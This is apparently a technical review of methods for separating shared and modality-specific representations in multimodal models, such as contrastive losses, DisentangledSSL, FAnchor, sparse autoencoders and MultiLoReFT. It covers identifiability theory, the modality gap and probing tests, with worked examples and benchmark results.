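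A better independence penalty does not solve the pairing problem. In the faulty arrangement of a, s and b, the shared and specific vectors of each modality are independent, so any HSIC between them is zero, and the error shows up only in the distance between paired vectors. PriMD's two losses together still allow the shared vectors to be constant. Constant vectors satisfy the distance loss, and they satisfy the independence penalty because a constant is independent of everything. The specific vectors can then hold all the content, including what the modalities have in common.

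*Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data* (2024) penalises this kind of leakage. A predictor tries to reconstruct one modality from the other's private representation, and the encoders learn to make that prediction fail. If the face's private vector contains the agitation s, it helps to predict the voice, and the loss is high. The penalty applies to both the swapped arrangement and the constant shared vectors. It depends on how good the predictor is, because content that a weak predictor cannot use will stay in the private representation unpenalised.

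## Separating features with contrastive and information-based objectives

A contrastive loss avoids two weaknesses of the similarity losses above. Its value depends on which face belongs to which voice, so shuffling the clips changes it, and constant vectors do not minimise it. It needs paired data but no labels. However, it rewards only content that the modalities share. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 (FactorCL, DisentangledSSL, RePercENT and FAnchor) add objectives for modality-specific content.

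### The InfoNCE loss

Suppose a batch has N clips, and two encoders turn the face and voice of clip i into vectors zᵢ and vᵢ. InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss, trains the encoders to match each face to its own voice among the N voices in the batch.

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is a similarity measure, usually the cosine, and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is a softmax, as in attention. Suppose a face has similarity 0.8 with its own voice and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with three others. With τ = 0.2, the right voice receives a share of 0.68 and the loss for this face is 0.38. Training can reduce the loss by raising the 0.8, which pulls the matched pair together, or by lowering the other similarities, which pushes mismatched pairs apart. Among the mismatched voices, the one at 0.6 affects the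 loss most, because its share is 0.25 and the other two have 0.03 each.

If both encoders output constants, each of the N candidate voices gets a probability of 1/N and the loss is log N, the same as for random guessing. CLIP computes the loss in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image, and averages the two.

The loss L also gives an estimate of the mutual information between the two vectors, log N − L, which on average is at most the true value. In the worked example, the speaker's face shows the bits s and a, and the voice shows s and b. If both encoders output only s, the face vector rules out voices with a different s but can't distinguish among the rest. With four clips, the lowest possible loss averages 1.22 bits, so the estimate is 2 − 1.22 = 0.78 bits. The estimate approaches the true value of 1 bit as the batch grows. In the faulty arrangement from the previous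 section, where the "shared" vectors held a for the face and s for the voice, the estimate is zero, so InfoNCE detects the error that MISA's losses miss.

The InfoNCE estimate of mutual information cannot exceed log N, where N is the batch size. With a batch of 64 clips, the estimate is therefore at most 6 bits, even if the modalities share more information.

### When shared information is enough

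The smile a is unrelated to the voice, so encoding it does not help pick the matching voice and does not lower the InfoNCE loss. In a short vector, it also takes up room that shared content could use. But the loss does not strictly rule out modality-specific content, because a copy of the whole face has as much mutual information with the voice as the shared content s alone does.

Whether the loss of a matters depends on the task. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, define multi-view redundancy, the assumption introduced earlier, formally: for some small ε,

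I(X₁; Y | X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂; Y | X₁) ≤ ε.

In words, once we know one modality, the other adds almost nothing about the target Y. For a photograph and its caption, this might hold if the target is whether the photograph shows a dog, but it fails if the target is the dog's name. The paper also gives the examples of cartoons with figurative captions, which share little information, and of medical sensors and robots' force sensors, which record things no other modality does.

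The paper proves that, without multi-view redundancy, contrastive representations that hold only shared content lose exactly the two conditional terms above. For Y = (s, a), the face and voice together give 2 bits about Y and I(X₁; Y | X₂) is 1 bit, so the representations keep 1 bit. The paper's bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier is then 50 per cent. This is also the exact rate, because the representations give s but a still has to be guessed.

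The theorem assumes that the representations contain no unique information, which InfoNCE encourages but does not guarantee. Its formula also gives the older measure of overlap, redundancy minus synergy, rather than redundancy alone. For the sarcasm target it gives −1 bit, although the true redundancy is 0, so the formula is reliable only when there is little synergy.

### FactorCL

FactorCL, the method in the same paper, was a first step towards keeping unique information too. It learns four representations: what each modality shares with the other about the target, and what each modality alone has about it. The objective for the face's unique part rests on the identity

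I(X₁; Y | X₂) = I(X₁; Y) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Y).

These terms can't be computed exactly, so training uses a lower bound, such as InfoNCE, for each term with a plus sign and an upper bound for each term with a minus sign. The result is a lower bound on the true objective, so raising it raises the minimum value the objective can have.

When there are no labels Y, FactorCL uses an altered copy of the input instead, such as a cropped or rotated image, and assumes that the original and the copy share only task-relevant information. That is a strong assumption. To learn about smiles, someone would need an alteration that preserves the smile and changes everything else about the face, and choosing it requires knowing the task.

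### Minimum necessary information

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, start from a criterion for an ideal shared representation. A representation Z₁ of the first modality holds the minimum necessary information (MNI) if

I(Z₁; X₁) = I(Z₁; X₂) = I(X₁; X₂).

If the last two terms are equal, Z₁ retains all the information the first modality contains about the second. If the first two are also equal, Z₁ contains nothing else. For the speaker with bits s, a and b, Z₁ = s satisfies the criterion because all three terms equal 1 bit.

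With real modalities, it is often impossible for a representation to keep all the shared information and nothing else. Suppose the face shows a good or a bad mood, each equally likely, and the voice shows the same mood nine times in ten. They share 0.53 bits. A representation of the face that keeps all 0.53 bits has to record the face's mood exactly, since any error would make the voice harder to predict. But the face's mood is a full bit, so the representation also contains 0.47 bits specific to the face, which can't be separated from the shared part.

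Wang and colleagues give an example with three fair bits c, a and b. The first modality is 1 if c or a is 1, and the second is 1 if c or b is 1. An observer who sees a 1 in the first modality can't tell whether c or a caused it. The modalities share 0.07 bits, but a representation of either one has to keep all 0.81 bits of its input to preserve them. More generally, minimum necessary information (MNI) is unattainable whenever two dependent modalities can produce every combination of values, which a little noise in both is enough to cause.

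### DisentangledSSL

The paper's method, DisentangledSSL, replaces the ideal with a compromise and trains in two steps. The first step learns the shared representation of each modality. For the first modality, it maximises

I(Z₁; X₂) − β I(Z₁; X₁ | X₂).

The first term rewards information about the other modality, and the second penalises information that the other modality does not have. β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. If the minimum necessary information (MNI) point is attainable, every positive β leads to it. If it is not, and the curve relating shared to specific content is strictly concave, the representation loses both kinds of content as β rises.

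In the example with the two moods, no value of β gives all of the shared content and none of the specific content. At β = 0, an exact copy of the face's mood is optimal. At β = 1, the optimum is a copy that is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, which keeps 0.41 of the 0.53 shared bits and cuts the specific content from 0.47 to 0.29 bits. Above about β = 1.8, the optimum is a constant.

The second step freezes the shared representations, C₁ and C₂, and learns the specific ones. For the first modality, it maximises

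I(Z₁, C₂; X₁) − λ I(Z₁; C₁).

The first term measures how well Z₁ and the other modality's shared representation together describe X₁. In the speaker example, the voice's shared vector already supplies s, so the face's specific vector has to supply the smile a. The second term penalises overlap between the face's specific and shared vectors.

DisentangledSSL's training losses approximate these formulas. InfoNCE replaces the terms to be maximised, and the β penalty becomes an extra reward for similarity between a clip's two shared vectors. Raising β therefore gives more weight to pulling matched pairs together, relative to pushing mismatched pairs apart. In the paper's simulations, a very high β made most of the vectors collapse to nearly the same point. An orthogonality loss replaces the λ penalty, but it can miss nonlinear dependence. The second step also relies on altered copies of the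 input, as FactorCL does.

Wang and colleagues tested the representations on five datasets from MultiBench, a collection of multimodal benchmarks. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each frozen representation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three random seeds in brackets. MIMIC contains intensive-care records, and the other four contain video clips with transcripts.

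| Dataset | CLIP-style training | Shared only | Specific only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 64.97 (0.60) | 63.16 (0.48) | 65.73 (0.09) | 66.44 (0.31) |
| MOSEI | 76.87 (0.45) | 76.94 (0.22) | 75.99 (0.60) | 77.45 (0.06) |
| MOSI | 64.24 (0.88) | 65.16 (0.81) | 51.70 (0.72) | 65.11 (0.80) |
| UR-FUNNY | 62.73 (0.92) | 64.14 (1.53) | 60.27 (1.28) | 64.24 (1.54) |
| MUSTARD | 56.04 (4.19) | 54.11 (1.51) | 61.60 (2.61) | 56.52 (2.18) |

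The paper's main comparison takes the best of the last three columns for each dataset: 61.60 against 56.04 on MUSTARD and 65.16 against 64.24 on MOSI. The MOSI gap is about the size of the spread between seeds. The MUSTARD gap is larger, at about two standard errors, but it comes from the specific representation alone. With both representations, the method is within half a point of CLIP-style training. Choosing the best of three results also favours the method over one with a single result.

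A cleaner test of β is a task where only shared information should help. In an experiment with 1,661 drugs, the model had to find the molecule that produced a given change in cells. The right molecule was among its top 30 guesses 22.8 per cent of the time with the β penalty and 20.2 per cent of the time without it, each with a spread of 0.45 points. On a second dataset, the figures were 30.8 and 29.7 per cent.

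For MOSI, the researchers set β to 0.01, which barely penalises modality-specific content in the shared vector. At β = 1, the shared vector's accuracy fell to 63.31. Whether a label is readable from the shared representation therefore depends partly on a setting that researchers tune for accuracy, so the MOSI row may not show that sentiment lies in what words and faces share.

### Pairs of modalities or one common anchor

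Learning a separate space for every subset of modalities, as the Tri-Subspaces model does, soon becomes impractical as modalities are added. *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) uses only pairs. For each modality i and each other modality j, it learns one vector for what i shares with j and one for what i has that j lacks. With words, face and voice, the words get four vectors, two for what they share with the face and with the voice, and two for what each of those lacks. The total number of vectors grows with the square of the number of modalities.

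RePercENT uses one module per modality to produce all of that modality's vectors. The module takes frozen embeddings of the input and has one learned query for each output vector. In its attention layer, the query for "shared with the face" and the query for "absent from the face" compete for the same input tokens. Since each modality's vectors depend only on that modality, they remain available when another modality is missing.

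Rizou and colleagues' objective has the same terms as DisentangledSSL's, except that they train all parts at once and penalise overlap between a modality's unique vector and the *other* modality's shared vector. They prove that, if MNI is attainable and the shared terms have enough weight, the ideal solution of the two-step method also maximises their joint objective. This does not rule out other maximisers that separate the content differently. When MNI is unattainable, they show only that the best value of the joint objective falls short of the ideal value by at most an amount that depends on how much shared information the compromise gives up.

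RePercENT used 7.3 million parameters, compared with 17.7 million for DisentangledSSL, and its accuracy was higher on MOSEI (77.99 against 74.33) but lower on MOSI (62.59 against 65.35). The DisentangledSSL figures come from a new run, which scored three points below the original paper's result on MOSEI. That difference is as large as most of the gaps between methods. The two papers also disagree about which part of the representation best predicts MOSI sentiment. RePercENT found that it was the unique part of the text, while DisentangledSSL found that it was the shared part.

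FAnchor, the method of Vo and colleagues, looks for content that all modalities have in common. Small networks called adapters turn each modality's frozen embedding into a shared vector of length 1. The average of a clip's shared vectors, rescaled to length 1, is the clip's anchor. Let zₘᵢ be the shared vector of modality m in clip i and Aᵢ the anchor. With M modalities and N clips, the loss, AnchorNCE, is

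L = −(1/MN) Σᵢ Σₘ log [ exp(zₘᵢ · Aᵢ/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(Aᵢ · Aⱼ/τ))^λ ].

The loss's numerator pulls each modality towards its clip's anchor, and its denominator pushes the anchors of different clips apart. Each modality is compared only with the anchor, so ten modalities require 10 comparisons per clip instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. Some earlier methods reduce the number of comparisons by using one modality, such as images, as the anchor for all others, but they can miss content that only the other modalities share.

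The anchor is an average that includes each vector being compared with it, so two vectors at right angles still have a similarity of 0.71 with their anchor. This makes the pull between modalities weaker than in InfoNCE. Raising the exponent λ has the opposite effect to raising DisentangledSSL's β. A higher λ gives more weight to spreading the anchors out, which rewards any information that distinguishes one clip from another, whether or not the modalities share it.

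FAnchor learns the private vectors by reconstruction. One decoder rebuilds a modality's embedding e from the anchor, and another adds a correction from the private vector w. The loss has two parts:

‖D₁(A) − e‖² + ‖D₁(A) + D₂(w) − e‖².

The first part makes the anchor account for as much of the embedding as it can by itself, which encourages the private vector to supply only the remainder. MISA's single reconstruction term does not favour any particular division of the content between the two vectors. FAnchor also prevents the reconstruction loss from changing the shared vectors. It needs neither altered copies of the input nor an orthogonality loss, but nothing penalises a private vector that repeats shared content. In the paper's tests, less shared content leaked into the private vectors than in rival methods, but some still did.

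Vo and colleagues tested how the shared vectors respond to misleading details by having models find each image's caption among the original captions and copies with one word replaced. When the new word was random, a fine-tuned CLIP ranked an altered caption first for 30.1 per cent of images, compared with 9.5 per cent for FAnchor. On a normal set of captions, however, the fine-tuned CLIP found the right one for 58.6 per cent of images and FAnchor for 50.7 per cent.

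When the voice and face in a clip are agitated but the words are calm, RePercENT puts the agitation in the vectors that face and voice share with each other, mixed with anything all three modalities share. FAnchor aims to keep it out of the shared vectors because the words lack it, so it should end up in the private vectors of both face and voice. Unlike the Tri-Subspaces model, neither method represents the agitation separately.

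### What block-identifiability means

Even a perfectly trained model might divide content wrongly between shared and modality-specific representations, if a wrong division minimises the loss equally well. An identifiability theorem rules this out under stated assumptions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that without such assumptions, many different sets of hidden factors can explain data from a single modality equally well. Paired modalities help because the pairing shows which content stays the same across them.

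Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved such a theorem for two modalities whose data are generated in different ways, and Vo and colleagues extended it to any number of modalities for AnchorNCE. Both results establish block-identifiability, meaning that the shared vector holds all the shared factors and nothing else, as in the earlier definition, but may mix them together. If the shared factors are agitation and tiredness, for example, the vector's first coordinate might combine both.

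The proof has three steps, and each depends on the alignment and spreading terms of the loss.

1. A perfect solution exists. Each encoder could undo the process that generated its data, keep the shared factors and stretch them so that they fill the output space evenly. The vectors of a clip would then be identical and as spread out as possible.
2. No solution can use specific content. If the face's vector changed with the smile, it would sometimes differ from the voice's vector, which has no access to the smile, and the alignment term would rise.
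3. No solution can lose shared content. The vectors have to fill a space with as many dimensions as there are shared factors, and a smooth function can do this evenly only if it is one-to-one.

The theorem therefore assumes the following about the data and the training:

- **Invertible generation.** A smooth, reversible function turns the hidden factors into each modality's data. A hand in front of the face breaks this assumption, because the image no longer determines the expression.
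- **Identical shared factors.** The shared factors have exactly the same value in every modality. The mood that agrees nine times in ten does not qualify. If the specific factors are also independent, as Vo and colleagues assume, the shared factors satisfy the MNI condition, so the theorem leaves out the hard cases that DisentangledSSL was designed for.
- **Independent specific factors.** The agitation in face and voice but not words is not identical across all three modalities, and it links two of the specific parts. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves block-identifiability for factors that any subset of modalities shares, on the condition that specific factors of different modalities do not influence each other.
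- **Continuous factors, and a known number of shared ones.** The bits in the examples above are not continuous, and in practice researchers have to guess the number.
- **Unlimited negative examples.** The proof applies to the limit of the loss as the number of mismatched clips goes to infinity, and to encoders that reach its exact minimum.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested what happens when some of these conditions hold and others fail. In simulated data, they used regression to predict each kind of factor from the learned vectors and measured the fit by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. With independent factors, R² was at least 0.99 for the shared factors and 0.00 for the specific ones. They also simulated "style" factors, which the modalities share only imperfectly. When the shared factors influenced style, R² for style rose to 0.87, because the shared factors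 partly predict it.

They then paired computer-generated pictures of objects with short descriptions. The vectors encoded the object's shape and position well, provided they had at least three or four dimensions, and mostly discarded image-specific features such as the background colour. But a classifier could also identify a text-specific feature from the vectors, namely which of five types of phrasing the description used, with 48 to 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the theorem not covering discrete factors such as phrasing.

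The theorem also does not establish how close a model trained on finite data comes to the ideal. Vo and colleagues prove that the gap between AnchorNCE and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of negative examples. One term in their bound is λe^(2/τ)/K. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, this term falls below 1 only when K exceeds about 485 million, while the batches in their factorization experiments held between 64 and 1,024 clips. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't show that, and a small gap in the loss doesn't imply a small error in the representation.

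The training set is also finite, so a sufficiently flexible pair of encoders could memorise it by assigning each clip an arbitrary point in the space. The face encoder might identify a clip by a scar, and the voice encoder might identify the same clip by an accent. Every pair would match and the points would be well spread, so the training loss would be as low as for the correct solution, even though the vectors held no shared content. The two encoders' vectors would not match on new clips, so only held-out data can reveal this failure.

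## Finding shared and specific features inside trained models

The training methods above assign shared content to a particular vector in advance. Most models in use have no such division. CLIP, for example, outputs one vector for an image and one for a caption, and nothing marks which parts of either vector hold shared content. An analyst has to find the shared and specific parts after training, and the obvious first step, measuring the distance between the vectors, is misleading.

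### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured CLIP's modality gap, the separation between its image and text vectors, on 5,000 photographs and their captions. The average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so the largest possible distance is 2. Models for video, medical images and protein sequences showed the same separation.

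Part of the gap exists before training. An untrained network maps almost every input to a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. In a randomly initialised image network, the cosine similarity between the vectors of two inputs averaged 0.99. Each random initialisation gives a different direction, so the outputs of two untrained encoders occupy different regions even if both receive the same images.

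Contrastive training then keeps the two encoders' vectors apart. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and caption vectors towards each other, the loss rose from its lowest value, at the original distance of 0.82. The effect appeared at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 and gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. They also trained two CLIP models from scratch, one with the gap removed at the start. In that model the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75, and in the ordinary one it grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

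Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, reporting that a simulation without the other suspected factors still ends with a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased training data.

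Whatever the cause, vectors can be far apart and still carry the same information, as with the face and voice encoders that had opposite signs. A gap need not prevent retrieval either. For example, suppose the image vector is (s, 2) and the caption vector is (s, −2), where s is +1 or −1 and both vectors are divided by √5 to give them length 1. A matching pair has the same s and a cosine similarity of −0.6, and the average image and caption vectors are 1.79 apart. Retrieval works because a caption with the wrong s has a lower similarity, −1.

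Real models behave similarly. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in six models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It was 0.75 in a large version of OpenCLIP and 1.04 in SigLIP, yet both models picked the right partner out of 256 candidates 81 per cent of the time. So distance can indicate sharing only when an image is closer to its own caption than to other captions.

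Closing the gap isn't evidence that the modalities share features either. Subtracting each modality's average from its vectors brings the two averages together even if the images and captions are unrelated. A smaller gap also doesn't reliably make a model better. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors and raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent with a narrower gap, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent with a wider one.

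### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks another model's vectors into simpler parts. It relies on the hypothesis that a vector is a sum of a few directions, each standing for one concept. A common version computes

z = TopK(E(x − b₀) + b), x̂ = D z + b₀,

where x is the vector to explain and z is a list of several thousand numbers. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and training adjusts E, D, b and b₀ to make the sum x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, which fires when it is not zero. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the inputs that make it fire most strongly.

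Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Using 600,000 vectors of COCO images and captions, they gave each feature a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. A feature that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. Features that score near 1 fire almost only for images, those near 0 almost only for captions, and those near 0.5 about equally for both.

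The most active features were the most reproducible. Across five autoencoders trained on the same SigLIP2 vectors from different random starts, matched features had an average similarity of only 0.16, where 1 means identical. But 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation, and those had a similarity of 0.92. The strongest features also stayed much the same when the training mixture varied from five images per caption to five captions per image. Rare features, such as one for yaks, may be meaningful, but another run might not find them.

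In all four models, almost all the activation belonged to features with scores near 0 or 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each feature's direction as a classifier to tell images from captions. Many of the strongest features did this very well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, so their directions had almost nothing to do with modality even though the features fired for only one. The scores alone therefore don't show that images and captions have almost nothing in common, which would be hard to reconcile with how well these models match them.

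### Shared content in single-modality features

An autoencoder's selection step can make a shared feature look specific to one modality. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the two largest scores, and the feature for "dog" scores 0.5 on both a photograph and its caption. On the photograph the other features score 0.6 and 0.2, so the dog feature is kept. On the caption they score 0.9 and 0.6, so it is set to zero. Over many such pairs the feature looks specific to images, although both vectors contain the same amount of "dog". Papadimitriou and colleagues explain their contradictory measurements this way.

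The two modalities may also encode a concept in different directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image vectors and text vectors. For each of 65 object categories in COCO, they found the image feature and the text feature that best picked out the category. The cosine distance between the two directions averaged 0.511, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Any two autoencoders would differ somewhat, but the image and text features were farther apart than features from two autoencoders trained on the same modality.

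An autoencoder trained on both modalities will then tend to use two features for one concept. If the concept's two directions are at a cosine distance of 0.5, a single feature halfway between them would lose a quarter of the squared length of each. Lee and colleagues prove that separate features give the lowest reconstruction error when there are enough features and few are active at once.

The split therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's loss. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, added a penalty on the codes z and w of a matching image and caption,

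Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²).

If the image and caption each activate a different feature at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they both activate the same feature at that strength, it is 1.41, so the penalty favours shared features. The penalty and a masking step that limits both codes to the same random subset of features together raised the accuracy of classifying CIFAR-10 images from the codes alone, without labelled examples, from 65.7 to 84.2 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent for CLIP's full vectors. CLIP itself did not change, so the ordinary autoencoder's codes had obscured shared content that CLIP's vectors already contained.

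Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any fully split set of features for well-aligned vectors can be turned into one in which every matching pair shares features. But the new set may need one extra feature per pair in the data, so the theorem does not show that a compact shared set exists.

A feature that fires for both modalities is not necessarily shared either. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained autoencoders with a different reward for similar codes, and when they set its weight too high, some features fired for every input. Such a feature gets a balanced modality score but doesn't help distinguish inputs. A feature can also mean different things in the two modalities. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), Liao, Yang and Wei checked for this inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative model that processes image patches and words in the same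 layers. They used language models to describe what activated each feature in images and in text, and to judge whether the descriptions agreed. Adding a penalty that made features follow coherent image regions increased the share of features with consistent descriptions by 4.3 per cent in one layer.

### A test that uses the pairs

The modality score can't show whether a single-modality feature holds shared content, because it ignores which image belongs to which caption. In the earlier example, the speaker's face shows agitation s and a smile a, and the voice shows only s. If one feature fires for agitated faces, another for smiling faces, and neither for voices, both have a modality score of 1, with faces taking the place of images. But the voice recording predicts the first feature perfectly and the second not at all.

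The deciding test is therefore to predict a feature's activation from the other modality. For an image feature, one trains a predictor on the matching captions, tests it on new pairs, and compares the result with that for shuffled pairs. If the matching captions do better, the feature encodes something that captions also carry, regardless of its direction or which inputs activate it. A failure is weaker evidence, since the predictor may be too simple. The result may also depend on whether the predictor uses the caption itself or CLIP's text embedding, because the text encoder may have discarded some of the caption's information.

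Lee and colleagues used a simple version of this idea. They measured the correlation between each image feature and each text feature over image-text pairs, then matched the features one to one to maximize the total correlation. Retrieval using the codes from the two separate autoencoders returned the right caption for 0.0 per cent of COCO images before this step and 16.0 per cent after it, compared with 6.1 per cent for a single autoencoder trained on both modalities. The step only renumbers the text features, so all the information behind this gain was already in features that fired for one modality.

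One-to-one matching can miss cases where one feature corresponds to several. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an image feature for surfboards corresponded to a cluster of text features. Their Bridge Score multiplies how often two features fire on matching pairs by the cosine similarity of their directions, so a feature can be linked to many others. But it gives lower scores to concepts that the modalities encode in different directions. At the average distance Lee and colleagues measured, the score would be about half what it would be for identical directions.

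Testing whether a model depends on a feature to match images with captions requires an intervention. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all single-modality features, rebuilt the vectors from the remaining ones, and measured how much less often an image or caption was matched to its partner. The table gives the drop in percentage points for an ordinary autoencoder and for one trained with their reward for similar codes.

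| Model | Ordinary autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP, large | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

In the ordinary autoencoder for CLIP, features that fired for only one modality clearly carried content that matching relied on. With the aligned autoencoders, removing such features nearly closed the modality gap, and the researchers conclude that this did not harm performance. That fits most of the models, but the smaller CLIP still lost 12.5 points. The result also depends on the type of autoencoder, since the same CLIP model lost only 5 points with an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

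The removed features may have held shared content even where the fall was near zero, since the remaining features may have carried the same content. All these figures also come from reconstructed vectors, which captured 74 to 89 per cent of the originals' variance.

### MultiLoReFT

Another option is to leave a trained model unchanged and learn which parts of its output are shared. Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026), in *MultiLoReFT*, start from two encoders, each trained earlier on a single modality, and freeze them. For an input pair the encoders give vectors h₁ and h₂. Training adjusts three matrices, Rₛ for the shared subspace and R₁ and R₂ for the specific ones, and four small networks that edit the vectors within those subspaces. The edited vector for the first modality is

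Φ₁ = h₁ + Rₛᵀ(f₁(h₁) − Rₛh₁) + R₁ᵀ(g₁(h₁) − R₁h₁).

If all the rows of the matrices have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then RₛΦ₁ = f₁(h₁), so the edit replaces the part of h₁ that lies in the shared subspace with the output of the network f₁. It does the same in the specific subspace with g₁ and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. The second modality has its own networks but uses the same Rₛ.

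The training uses no task labels. One loss applies HSIC, the independence penalty described earlier, between the shared and specific parts and between the two specific parts. Another keeps the shared subspace at right angles to the specific ones. A contrastive loss combines each modality's specific part with the *other* modality's shared part and trains the combination to identify the original vector, which makes the result depend on the pairing. During training, the method removes directions that contribute little, at most a tenth of a subspace at a time, so nobody has to choose the subspaces' sizes in advance.

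MultiLoReFT shows what one can extract from the encoders' frozen vectors, not how the original encoders organised their content. The encoders learned separately and had no common space, and the shared subspace belongs to the edited vectors. Sparse autoencoders are used to answer a different question.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the separation with linear probes. The probes had the following accuracy, in per cent, on CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 clips of actors speaking fixed sentences.

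| Attribute | Shared | Video-specific | Audio-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence spoken | 68.5 | 24.5 | 99.2 |
| Race | 50.1 | 85.7 | 50.6 |
| Sex | 90.1 | 69.6 | 66.9 |

Each attribute is easiest to decode from the part where one would expect it, but the separation is incomplete. Sex is both audible and visible, so it belongs in the shared part, but it can also be decoded to some extent from both specific parts. The spoken sentence is harder to judge because lip movements show some of it, so the 68.5 per cent may reflect both shared content and leakage from the audio.

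On photographs with English or French captions, the text-specific part predicted the caption's language with 99.7 per cent accuracy and the shared part with 77.2 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The shared part is the average of a shared vector from the photograph and one from the caption. The photograph does not reveal the language, so the language information in the shared part must come from the caption.

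In a simulation with known factors, two other methods leaked more shared information into their modality-specific parts than MultiLoReFT did. The shared factor could be identified from those parts at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 and 61.5 per cent for MultiLoReFT's two specific parts.

The gains in prediction were small. The edited vectors gave 76.0 per cent accuracy for emotion on CREMA-D, against 74.9 for joining the frozen ones, and 61.1 against 58.8 for humour on UR-FUNNY. The edited vectors also did better than the frozen ones when one modality was missing, which suggests that each had gained some information that helps to predict the other.

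## Testing whether shared and specific features were separated

Probes like those that found a caption's language in MultiLoReFT's shared part are the standard way to check a separation. They test for preservation and leakage. Preservation means that the shared representation holds everything the modalities have in common, and each specific representation holds what only its own modality carries. Leakage is shared-to-private if the face's specific vector contains the speaker's agitation s, which both face and voice show. It is private-to-shared if the shared vector contains the smile a, which only the face shows.

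A leakage score means little without a preservation score for the same vector, because a vector can easily meet one requirement while failing the other. A copy of the whole input, for example, preserves all the shared content but also keeps everything specific to each modality. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a very high β made the shared vectors collapse, and their accuracy on a modality-specific label fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. On leakage alone this looks like a perfect result, but the vectors had also lost the shared content.

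### What a linear probe can and cannot detect

The test needs targets already known to be shared or specific. The researcher trains one probe, usually logistic regression, for each combination of representation and target, and measures its accuracy on new data. In the speaker example, a probe on an ideal shared vector predicts *s* correctly every time and *a* correctly half of the time, and a probe on an ideal face-specific vector does the reverse.

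A linear probe can miss information that a vector encodes non-linearly. If s and a are each coded as +1 or −1, and the face's specific vector is (a, a·s), then multiplying the two entries gives s, so the vector leaks the agitation completely. But neither entry is correlated with s, so logistic regression gives both a weight of zero and predicts at chance. A probe with a hidden layer would detect the agitation.

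The orthogonality penalty in DisentangledSSL and RePercENT can also miss non-linear dependence, so a model trained with it can pass the linear test while information still leaks between the shared and specific features. A non-linear probe is a more independent check. Probe accuracy above chance on new data is good evidence that the information is present, but a probe can also score at chance when the information is there.

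Probes can also overstate a problem, because a model may not use information that a probe can read. *Hölder++* (Vo, Martínez-García and Valera, 2026) compares six models that generate pairs of images, a handwritten digit and a photographed house number showing the same digit. The digit is shared, so it should not be readable from a private vector. Yet a linear classifier identified it from the private vector of the handwritten image 24 to 67 per cent of the time, where guessing gives about 10 per cent. The researchers then combined a fixed private vector with random shared vectors and classified the images that the model generated. The private vector's digit appeared only 10 to 17 per cent of the time, averaged over several directions of generation, and the figure was 17 per cent for the model whose digit had been readable 67 per cent of the time.

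### Clevr-4: an experiment with known answers

Clevr-4 is a set of computer-generated images, each showing objects that all have the same shape, colour and texture. Each attribute has ten possible values, chosen independently. Vo and colleagues paired every image with a caption naming all three attributes, then turned the images grey, so colour was specific to the text while shape and texture were shared. They passed the images and captions through a frozen CLIP model, trained FAnchor and four other methods on its outputs, and varied the length of the shared and private vectors from 4 to 64 numbers.

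The shared vectors from FAnchor and the strongest of the other methods predicted shape and texture almost perfectly once they had more than eight dimensions. FactorCL's shared vectors did not capture texture. FAnchor's private text vector predicted colour with 100 per cent accuracy at every length, while the other methods needed longer vectors.

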